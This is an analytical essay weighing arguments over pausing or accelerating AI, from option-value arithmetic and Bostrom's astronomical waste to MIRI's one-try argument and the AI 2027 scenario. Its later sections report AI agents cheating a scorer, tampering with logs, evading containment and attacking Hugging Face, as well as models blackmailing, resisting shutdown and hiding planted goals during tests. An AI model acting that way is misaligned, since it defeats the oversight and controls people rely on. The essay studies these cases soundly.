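In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Loggers can still cut down a preserved forest next year, but nobody can bring back an ancient forest once it is cleared. Preserving it keeps both choices open, which is worth something extra if the owners will soon know more about the forest's value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra worth option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying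 an irreversible decision.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case launching it brings a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of causing a permanent disaster with a loss of 200. Never launching is worth 0. The expected value of launching now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40, so launching is the better choice if the only options are now and never.

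Now suppose that people can wait ten years. The delay lowers the benefit of a safe launch from 100 to 90, but by then researchers will know for certain whether the system is safe. People will launch it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, which is 32 more than launching now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for what the information contributes. If *L* is the value of launching later, *N* the value of not launching, and E stands for the expected value, the information is worth

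E[max(*L*, *N*)] − max(E[*L*], E[*N*]).

The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the facts, which is 72. The second is what they can expect if they wait but learn nothing before choosing. Their best choice is then to launch anyway, for 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200, or 32. The information is therefore worth 40, and since the delay loses 8, the net gain from waiting is 32. The value of the information is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn, but it can be zero or too small to make up for the delay.

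| What happens | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn for certain whether the system is safe | 40 | 72 |
| They detect half of the dangerous systems | 40 | 52 |
| They learn nothing | 40 | 32 |
| They learn for certain, but the delay costs 60 instead of 10 | 40 | 32 |
| They learn for certain, but people could undo a bad launch at a cost of 10 | 78 | 72 |

The last row describes most ordinary products, which companies can sensibly release and then repair. Even when people can't undo a bad launch, waiting is the wrong choice if they would learn too little or lose too much in the meantime. The OECD makes both points, and gives climate change as an example of a problem that grows while governments wait for better evidence.

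Sometimes people can learn only by acting. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers cases where only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, yields new information, and finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear. Techno-optimists who expect AI to become safe through use make a similar assumption, and Bostrom tries to avoid the problem with a late pause for testing.

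Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result only for all-or-nothing choices or for benefits that rise in a straight line, whereas the speed of AI development is a matter of degree. Some later economists found cases in which people who expect to learn more should commit more heavily at first, not less. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the original result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

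### Permanent losses on both sides

Sunstein warns that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear reactors, which carry a different risk of lasting harm. He concludes that governments often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and must compare the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

Delaying AI also causes irreversible losses, since a later cure can't bring back patients who died before it arrived. So the risk community can't win the argument just by pointing out that extinction is permanent.

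A government that delays AI this year can still reverse that decision next year, although it can't save the people who have died in the meantime. After a launch that kills everyone, nobody is left to decide anything. Waiting therefore has option value, but the deaths count against it, like the 10 or the 60 in the example. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are enough to make many long delays a mistake.

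It might be possible to reduce the harm from a delay. A commenter on the essay that weighed a year of delay against ten percentage points of extinction risk suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. The essay's author replied that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these needed other industries first, including large plants for liquefying helium. The author expects general AI agents to speed up all of this work, and thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous. The MRI example is a good reason to expect less from narrow tools. But engineers built those helium plants without AI, so it doesn't show that medicine would stop advancing during a delay.

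### Bostrom's argument from future generations

Bostrom's 2026 model mostly leaves out people who will exist only if humanity survives, but *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) centres on them. The Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10^10 people around each star, the supercluster would have room for 10^23 people. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

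Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to move as fast as possible. A delay removes only the beginning of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. If that future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, or ten million times as much. This is roughly how he concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

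Counting future generations reverses many of the person-affecting results. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a hundredth of that risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which prevents 16 million expected deaths among people now alive. Up to 62 million people die during that year, so someone who counts only people now alive should launch immediately. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should accept a delay of about two million years for the same 0.2-point reduction.

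That person shouldn't wait two million years, because other dangers threaten future generations too. With Ord's figure of 0.07% a year for those dangers, Binder's formula gives a best delay of about 110 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to between 6% and 7%. So one person would launch today and another would wait more than a century, even though they agree on the facts about AI.

Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people now alive will benefit from the new technology only if they survive until it arrives. His 2026 paper works out this exception. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss caused by delay, but according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who cite the argument now usually mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling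 it badly.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 forum post, lists four: having twice the resources is twice as good, people now alive can be replaced without moral loss, a delay doesn't change how good the later civilisation is, and the distant future counts as much as the present. The post challenges the third by arguing that if a million years of cultural and biological change couldn't spoil the future, it is unclear why anyone should worry so much about giving AI the right values. This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but a much weaker one to a delay of ten years.

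Bostrom says that the conclusion holds even if the future is discounted somewhat. It doesn't hold at a steady rate of 3% a year, which makes a life 1,000 years from now count for about a ten-trillionth of a life today. A population of 10^23 is roughly ten trillion times the present one, so if it existed 1,000 years from now, it would count for no more than the people alive today. Settling the supercluster would take far longer than that, because even light takes millions of years to cross it. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, arguing that suffering is no less bad for happening later.

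The argument also depends on humanity becoming safe after it survives AI. If other dangers continued to pose a 0.07% risk of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last only about 1,400 more years. One percentage point of extinction risk would then shorten humanity's expected future by 14 years instead of ten million. Extinction would still be far worse than eight billion deaths, but a delay of centuries would be much harder to justify.

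### Could a pause become permanent?

Techno-optimists can also use the argument against a pause. Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. A pause would therefore qualify if it led to a ban that no later generation could lift, and if humanity needed advanced AI to reach its potential.

Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction from launching AI from 10% to 5%, but has a 6% chance of never ending. If permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the chance of a good outcome with the pause is 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89%, compared with 90% for an immediate launch. On that assumption, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 5%. Someone who thinks a permanent ban would be much better than extinction, because people could still live well under it, can accept a higher chance of the pause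 becoming permanent.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how a pause might outlast its original purpose. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month halt at some of its nuclear plants, which became part of a plan to close all of them. If governments required proof that an AI system was safe, developers might be unable to provide it for decades, because a system could hide its intentions. Governments might also keep extending the pause for fear that ending it could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. People who wanted to protect their jobs could campaign to keep it.

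The post's author put the chance of a long pause at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Such a pause could still end eventually, and the author considers a permanent ban possible but not particularly plausible. Past restrictions on research have varied in how long they lasted. Governments have kept their bans on human cloning, but they soon lifted a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

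The same post gives reasons to doubt that a ban could last. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international agreement made chips ten times as expensive, this trend could bring the price back down within about a decade. In computer vision, researchers estimated that better algorithms also halved the necessary computing every nine months. The author concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, whose effects on politics and culture might outlast the ban.

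These points weaken the worry that a pause would become permanent, because a pause this hard to maintain will probably collapse. One commenter argued that most countries would rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule, so pausing AI adds little to the danger of a global tyranny. The author replied that totalitarian governments were common and powerful in the twentieth century, and that about a quarter of people already live in closed autocracies. That makes tyranny in some countries likely, but a permanent ban would need every capable country to take part. A fixed end date would reduce the danger further, although the German example shows that governments can change a date.

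### Would an AI civilisation make up for the loss?

The pro-acceleration essay with the two trade-offs argues that human extinction would not necessarily waste the cosmic future, because the AI systems that destroyed humanity could settle space themselves. The essay calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". Eight billion people would die, which the author regards as an absolute disaster, but the 10^23 later lives could still exist in another form. On this view, one should compare those deaths with the lives AI could save, which returns to the person-affecting arithmetic.

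The essay describes Bostrom's argument too narrowly, because his definition covers a future of drastically reduced value as well as an empty one. But it does raise a difficulty for some of his followers. A utilitarian who thinks it doesn't matter which people exist, as long as their lives are good, has no obvious reason to insist that they be human, and Bostrom's larger estimate even includes minds that run on computers. Such a utilitarian would therefore have to ask how good the AI civilisation would be.

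An AI civilisation would have to be almost exactly as good as a human one for the cosmic future not to affect the calculation. If it were 99% as good, replacing humanity would lose 1% of the future's value, and on Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. A defender of the essay could reply that the AI civilisation might just as well turn out better than ours, and that nobody knows which is more likely. This position is more defensible, but it requires the possible gains and losses to balance almost perfectly.

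One reason to expect a loss is that the AI systems might not be conscious. The essay quotes Bostrom's image of "a Disneyland without children", a world full of technical marvels that nobody is there to enjoy. It calls this worry confused because it assumes without justification that biological brains have a special quality that sophisticated computers will lack. If brains have no such quality, machines can be conscious. But it doesn't follow that every machine clever enough to defeat humanity would be, since a machine might be intelligent without feeling anything. Someone who gives the AI systems a 90% chance of being conscious should still allow for a 10% chance that the whole future would be worthless.

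Conscious AI systems might also pursue things of little value, or live miserable lives. The author argues that today's models behave ethically in most conversations, which is a reason to think they won't kill everyone. That behavior is much weaker evidence about the systems that would exist after a takeover, because those systems would have killed eight billion people. Humans have also conquered and killed, and many of their descendants built societies worth living in, so a violent beginning doesn't prove that what follows is worthless. But human conquerors had children with human feelings, and nobody knows whether a hostile AI's successors would have anything similar.

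Finally, human survival might matter in itself. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, in which people mourn the loss of something unique. Someone who regrets the extinction of elephants doesn't think a new species of equal value would make up for it. Sunstein applies the idea to nature, not to humanity, but many people probably feel the same way about their own species. On this view, replacement by AI systems would be a terrible loss even if those systems were happy and wise. But Bostrom's enormous numbers still wouldn't apply, because humanity's survival is a single good on this view, and Sunstein's account gives no way to decide how many years of delay it is worth.

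The essay also argues that readers who still think an AI civilisation would be worthless would have to show that a delay does more than postpone the day when AI controls the world. They would also have to show that its effects would be permanent and predictable, rather than fading over the very long run. The author calls this an extraordinarily strong claim that most people would doubt if somebody made it about housing policy or a war.

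Extinction is an exception to this rule because its effects don't fade. If a delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, humanity survives in one case out of a hundred where it would otherwise have died out. The difference disappears only if something else destroys humanity later, or if AI eventually takes over in an equally bad way. The author seems to think that control by AI is inevitable and that the main question is when it happens. The risk community thinks it also matters how it happens, because people can still set conditions if they hand over power to systems they have tested, but not if AI kills them.

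## Does AI fail in ways earlier technologies did not?

Engineers usually make a machine safe by building it, watching what goes wrong and fixing the faults. Many techno-optimists expect AI to become safe in the same way. The risk community replies that AI may fail in new ways, so the safety record of earlier technologies may not carry over to it.

### The record of earlier machines

Aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthetics all became safer with use, and techno-optimists treat them as AI's reference class, the past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. In their November 2025 essay for Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu add electricity to the list. They give no accident figures, but few people would dispute the general trend.

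The list leaves out inventions that turned out badly. Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, agrees that technology has done people an enormous amount of good overall, but he calls the inference that each new technology must therefore be good "the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". He writes that more efficient fentanyl production has been a disaster and that the invention of cigarettes was bad for humanity, although learning to dry herbs and make matches was useful. Ocean-crossing ships were bad for the people already living in the Americas. One of his readers objected that techno-optimists don't think every technology is good, only that activists and officials shouldn't decide which ones to allow. That objection is about who should decide, and it gives no reason to expect AI to be safe.

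The argument from past technologies is narrower than the one Yglesias attacks, because it claims only that machines get safer as people use them. Cigarettes are a problem for this claim too, because companies sold them for decades and changed them many times without making smoking safe. People discover a fault quickly through use only when the harm comes soon and is easy to trace. Everyone notices a plane crash, and the airline loses money, but a smoker's cancer appears decades after the company sold the cigarettes.

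### Dangers that people recognised late

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) lists asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as inventions whose makers meant to help people. The same chemist, Thomas Midgley, invented leaded petrol and developed the first commercial use of CFCs (The New York Times, *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History’s Biggest Mistakes*). Refrigerators containing CFCs were safe for their owners, so testing them in kitchens would not have shown that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

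Leaded petrol failed differently, because people knew about the danger. When Midgley announced in 1921 that traces of lead stopped engines from knocking, people had long known that lead was toxic, as Sutton points out in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. Many experts warned about the health effects in 1925, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, but countries began to phase the fuel out only in the 1970s. Nielsen explains such cases by arguing that the benefits seemed too large and the harms were too easy to dispute. Fifty years of experience with the fuel did not make it safe, because it still contained lead.

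A techno-optimist can answer that people recognised the dangers of lead and CFCs in time to survive them. Governments restricted the products and companies found substitutes. This is a fair point, but both products did their harm gradually, and neither could act to prevent a ban, although their manufacturers could lobby against one.

A hidden danger can also appear all at once. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert took part in the reaction. The designers were outstanding scientists, but they discovered their mistake only by setting off the bomb. The fallout caused many deaths, Nielsen says, though people dispute the exact number, and it exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

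### How closely does training control behaviour?

Mechanize cites AI's own record as well as those of cars and planes. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's language models became far better at following instructions, even though OpenAI had not first discovered a general solution to alignment. It released models, saw what went wrong and fixed the problems in later versions.

Mechanize also has an explanation for this success. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who love ice cream. Nobody could have predicted the ice cream, and they think nobody can predict what a trained system will pursue once it has more power. Mechanize replies that evolution is a much cruder process than training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains much less information than a brain and none of what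 a person learns during life. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers that determine the network's behaviour to move its output closer to a target.

On this view, training an AI system is more like raising a child than like the evolution of a species. Mechanize gives the example of someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral, and who will very probably think so too.

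This reply weakens the comparison with evolution. But developers' precise control over a network's numbers does not extend to what it will do in situations training never covered. Likewise, in the lending example, upbringing predicted people's views well only while conditions stayed similar. Christian Europe condemned interest for centuries, then largely accepted it as commerce grew.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares AI training to training a tiger not to bite. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the tiger learns to connect biting with punishment but does not come to care whether its trainer lives. MIRI accepts that AI training is much less random than natural selection, but expects it to produce behaviour that matches the developers' aims only under familiar conditions.

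The two sides also interpret the same misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, in cheating on programming tasks by the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in Anthropic's finding that several models would kill a person in a fictional scenario to preserve themselves. Mechanize answers that blackmail and cheating are very human, and that such behaviour is rare. Neither point is very reassuring about more powerful systems, because a blackmailer with superhuman abilities would be dangerous even if its motives were human, and a fault that appears in one conversation in a million would appear every day in a system that has millions of conversations a day.

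### Machines that might resist repair

MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable AI system might try to prevent its own repair, whereas a worn lift cable does nothing to stop an engineer from replacing it. MIRI's example of persistence is Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches for another way to win whenever an opponent blocks its plan. Companies want AI systems with the same persistence because long projects constantly run into difficulties.

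A developer who wants to change such a system's goal is an obstacle to that goal, because the system would then stop working towards it. So is anyone who wants to switch the system off. MIRI's argument requires only that the system have a goal and be able to see what would prevent it from achieving that goal, not that it fear death or hate people. But Grace's objections suggest that a system may be able to do long tasks well without pursuing any goal so single-mindedly.

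A system might also behave well only while people are testing it. In a 2024 experiment that MIRI cites, Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. The experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but because Anthropic planted this one deliberately, it does not show how often such aims arise by accident. MIRI says Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, made similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview. Apollo's results appear in that model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

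Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a dangerous flaw. If the flaw appears in 1% of tests, a flawed system would pass 500 tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so 500 passes lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.2%. But if a flawed system can always recognise a test and behave well, the chance is still 20% after 500 passes.

Copying makes a missed flaw more serious. In 2019 regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes with a common cause, because planes of the same design share their faults. A company can run millions of copies of one AI model, all with the same flaws. This differs from the aircraft mainly in scale. The difference would be more fundamental if the copies worked together or could stop people from shutting them down.

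### The first try that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares are best known for the argument that people will get only one try. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, Before, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, After, a system or group of systems could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can safely test their methods only in the first period, because nobody would survive to learn from a fatal failure in the second. So the methods have to work in conditions where nobody has tried them.

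They illustrate the difference with a co-worker, Bob, whom somebody wants to make dictator of the country. One could test whether Bob abuses power by first making him mock dictator of a town. Good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out.

Developers could try to trick a system into believing it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system weak enough to fall for the trick differs from one that sees a real chance. They raise the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, since that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

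They also don't think a long record of success is enough. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but its predictions would have been wrong for cargo sent between the stars at close to the speed of light. The only early hints of this were small anomalies, such as a slight error in Mercury's predicted orbit.

Physicists have faced a similar problem. In 1946, Nielsen says, they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly calculated that it would not. If they had been wrong, nobody could have corrected the mistake after the first explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people sometimes succeed on the first try, and give the designers of space probes as an example. But they think AI researchers have nothing comparable to the strong theories those designers relied on.

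The one-try argument is a good reason not to treat tests of weaker systems as proof of safety. But we can't infer from it how likely an untested method is to fail. Newton's theory, for example, worked for the first flights to the Moon. Whether alignment methods also carry over depends on how much changes between the last system people can safely test and the first one that could overpower them.

### Does gradual progress allow more tries?

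Mechanize expects that change to be small. A wide range of systems lies between one that is powerless and one that could easily take over the world, and these systems could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. The essay compares them to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. If parents used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have many generations to notice and correct problems. Mechanize expects the same of AI.

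In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the one-try argument replies that people can learn from failures before the gap, but after it "failure kills the observer". Crossing the gap gradually doesn't change this, because a method that worked before it still has to work after it.

Both points are correct, and how much gradual progress helps depends on whether the system that goes wrong is rash or cautious. A rash system would try to seize power too early and fail, giving people a warning and a chance to study what happened. In the debate around *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post defending the book, the defender allows that such a failed attempt might provide useful information, while a critic suspects the real disagreement is whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot. A cautious system would wait until it was likely to succeed.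 Its abilities could grow smoothly for years while it behaved well, and then its behaviour could change suddenly.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that humans need to align only systems about as capable as themselves. Those systems could then build slightly more capable successors that people could still trust, and so on. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its good behaviour, ten generations would succeed about 90% of the time. With a 95% chance, this falls to about 60%, and with a 90% chance, to about 35%. Humans could improve these odds by checking every generation, as long as they could still recognise a bad one.

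The available time also matters. One commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thinks a three-year period with systems of roughly human ability would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. A third of that would still be about 30%, three times Ord's estimate.

Institutions may not have three years for slow trial and error. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that they will have no time for it if AI speeds up research enough. Even smooth progress might only postpone the danger. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that one lineage determined to spread as fast as possible would be enough to start a struggle for resources. That prediction is very speculative, but patching one company's models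 would not solve the problem it describes.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about the range that Mechanize describes, because the agents could get around some human controls but could not take over the world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, which the company was testing on difficult hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

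OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a coordinated attack that lasted several days. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to get the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

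The agents seldom gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced it.

This finding gives some support to both sides of the dispute about training. Mechanize can say that OpenAI got the behavior it trained for, since it rewarded its agents for cheating. But OpenAI didn't mean to do so, and MIRI worries that developers can't reliably tell what they are rewarding. In this case, a company with some of the most experienced researchers in the field failed to notice in time.

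At the start of July, OpenAI discovered that agents had misused one of its internal services. It closed the security holes it knew about and rebuilt the service, but by July 8 agents had regained access to the internet and set up another message board. This is a problem for the comparison with aircraft, because a wing has no goal that would lead it to work around a repair. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, not to defeat the repair as such, but the repair was in their way. MIRI expects a persistent system to treat obstacles in roughly this way.

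### A warning or an ordinary accident?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It says capable agents without proper safeguards can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human told them to take. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

Some critics of the AI companies think that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, also blames the company's sloppiness. He argues that these systems are meant to break into servers, so they showed no surprising new ability.

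Newport wrote before the detailed reports came out in August. He describes one system carrying out one odd plan, but the incident involved hundreds of agents with separate tasks that found a way to communicate and worked together for days. Still, he and Khlaaf are right that OpenAI was careless. An internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and the people who handled the security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs. The incident still matters to the risk argument, since future developers may also be careless, with more capable systems.

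Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, treats the incident as a kind of upper bound on how bad things could be, because the safeguards OpenAI left out might have made a great difference. OpenAI later found that agents doing the same kind of task could be over a hundred times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. It also says that its monitoring system, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

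A hundredfold reduction is less comforting if there are many more agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in an attack without the safeguards, and one in 100,000 with them. A company with a million such runs would still have ten attacks every day if it did that many daily. The real number would probably be much lower, because most customers don't give agents impossible hacking tasks. Marcus's upper bound also applies only to the models of July 2026, and later ones may be more capable.

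Other details count against the most frightening interpretation. The agents tried to disguise their cheating, sometimes by tampering with records of their actions, but they were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, so copies of a model do not all behave alike. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI was also able to stop the agents once it realised what was happening. The incident doesn't prove that AI systems want power, but a system pursuing only a good score still did serious damage, and the one-try argument doesn't require hostility.

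On the techno-optimist reading, OpenAI found a fault and is repairing it. The company now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing, and it is training agents to stop when a task is impossible. After a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) goes further and argues that people should welcome such incidents because they lead to better protection.

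The essay's model is the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A national emergency response team was announced five weeks later, and at first it had only four part-time workers. A wider network of such teams was not in place until about 2005, and the essay admits that people do not have that long to prepare for AI agents.

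The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that even perfect management can't prevent accidents in some complex systems. He thought this might be a reason to redesign or abandon a technology. The essay replies that society can decide to accept the accidents if they cost less than a redesign. This argument is reasonable for accidents on the scale of the Morris worm, but it can't justify accepting one that kills everyone.

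Repair also depends on finding out what went wrong. METR, which tests AI systems, has called for independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned repairs would address those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI had six days on site, and their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and its planned repairs.

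A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wants neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate, and its independence has helped make flying safe. Techno-optimists who expect AI to become safe the way aviation did therefore have good reason to want a similar body for AI.

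## Do catastrophe scenarios assume a world that stands still?

Some techno-optimists complain that in catastrophe scenarios, AI becomes enormously capable while everyone else's defences stay as they are today. In July 2025 one of them, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this complaint in detail about a well-known scenario. The scenario's lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, answered him point by point.

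### The plot of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI to speed up AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can outdo the best human programmers, and by December it has one much better than people at every intellectual task. (According to a later note, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later.) Training rewards the systems for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, so they end up with goals the company never intended. One of them, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

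When researchers find signs of trouble, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each result. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to AI whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives. If it races on, Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials and generals leave more and more decisions to it. American and Chinese AI systems build huge robot armies, then negotiate a peace and merge into a single system, Consensus-1, which has no rival. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

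The world changes quickly in *AI 2027*. Factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and most diseases have cures by late 2029. But the scenario includes few accidents or surprises. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that he and his colleagues probably should have included more. An upheaval with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but a five-year story should contain almost two such upheavals on average. They could help humanity or make things worse.

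### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects mainly to the scenario's ending. He argues that the leading AI in AI 2027 gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. Yet a graphic published with the scenario shows cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. People who could cure ageing should also have much better protection against a virus than people had in 2025.

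He starts with disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could clean indoor air, sensors could tell people within hours that they were infected, and new treatments could strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 together. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, and each case infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing 15 by 18 gives less than one new infection per case, so an outbreak would die out. But this assumes everyone has the protections. If half the population had none and everyone mixed freely, each infected person in the unprotected half would still infect seven or eight other unprotected people. A designed disease could also spread more easily than measles.

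Buterin is also optimistic about computer security, and admits he is more so than most experts. He argues that an attacker will find many bugs if no one else has a bug-finding AI, but if everyone has one, programmers can find and fix the bugs before they release the software. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that an AI tool compiled, which is weak support for such a large claim. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't secure the machines that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the scenario.

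The third defence is against persuasion. Buterin wants people to get information from many separate sources, and to have a personal AI that warns them when someone is manipulating them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. The personal AI needn't be as clever as the AI doing the persuading, because its user would be thinking too. He doubts everyone would have such help in time, but thinks politicians, civil servants and programmers could.

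He doesn't claim that humans would win. A war with biological weapons would be extremely dangerous whatever they did. But an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. This is reasonable, but deterrence may only postpone the attack. Consensus-1 waits until it is almost certain of success, and Lifland tells AXRP that such a system would lose very little by waiting.

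### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) sees no contradiction in people having miraculous medicine while being helpless against the AI. Almost all the new technologies in the story come from OpenBrain's AI, its Chinese counterpart, or systems derived from them. He imagines the leading companies buying up or crushing their competitors in 2028, although the published race ending doesn't describe this. People have cures because the AI provides them, and it has no reason to provide defences against itself. This also answers Buterin's argument about secure software, because the superintelligent copies that could write it work for the attacker.

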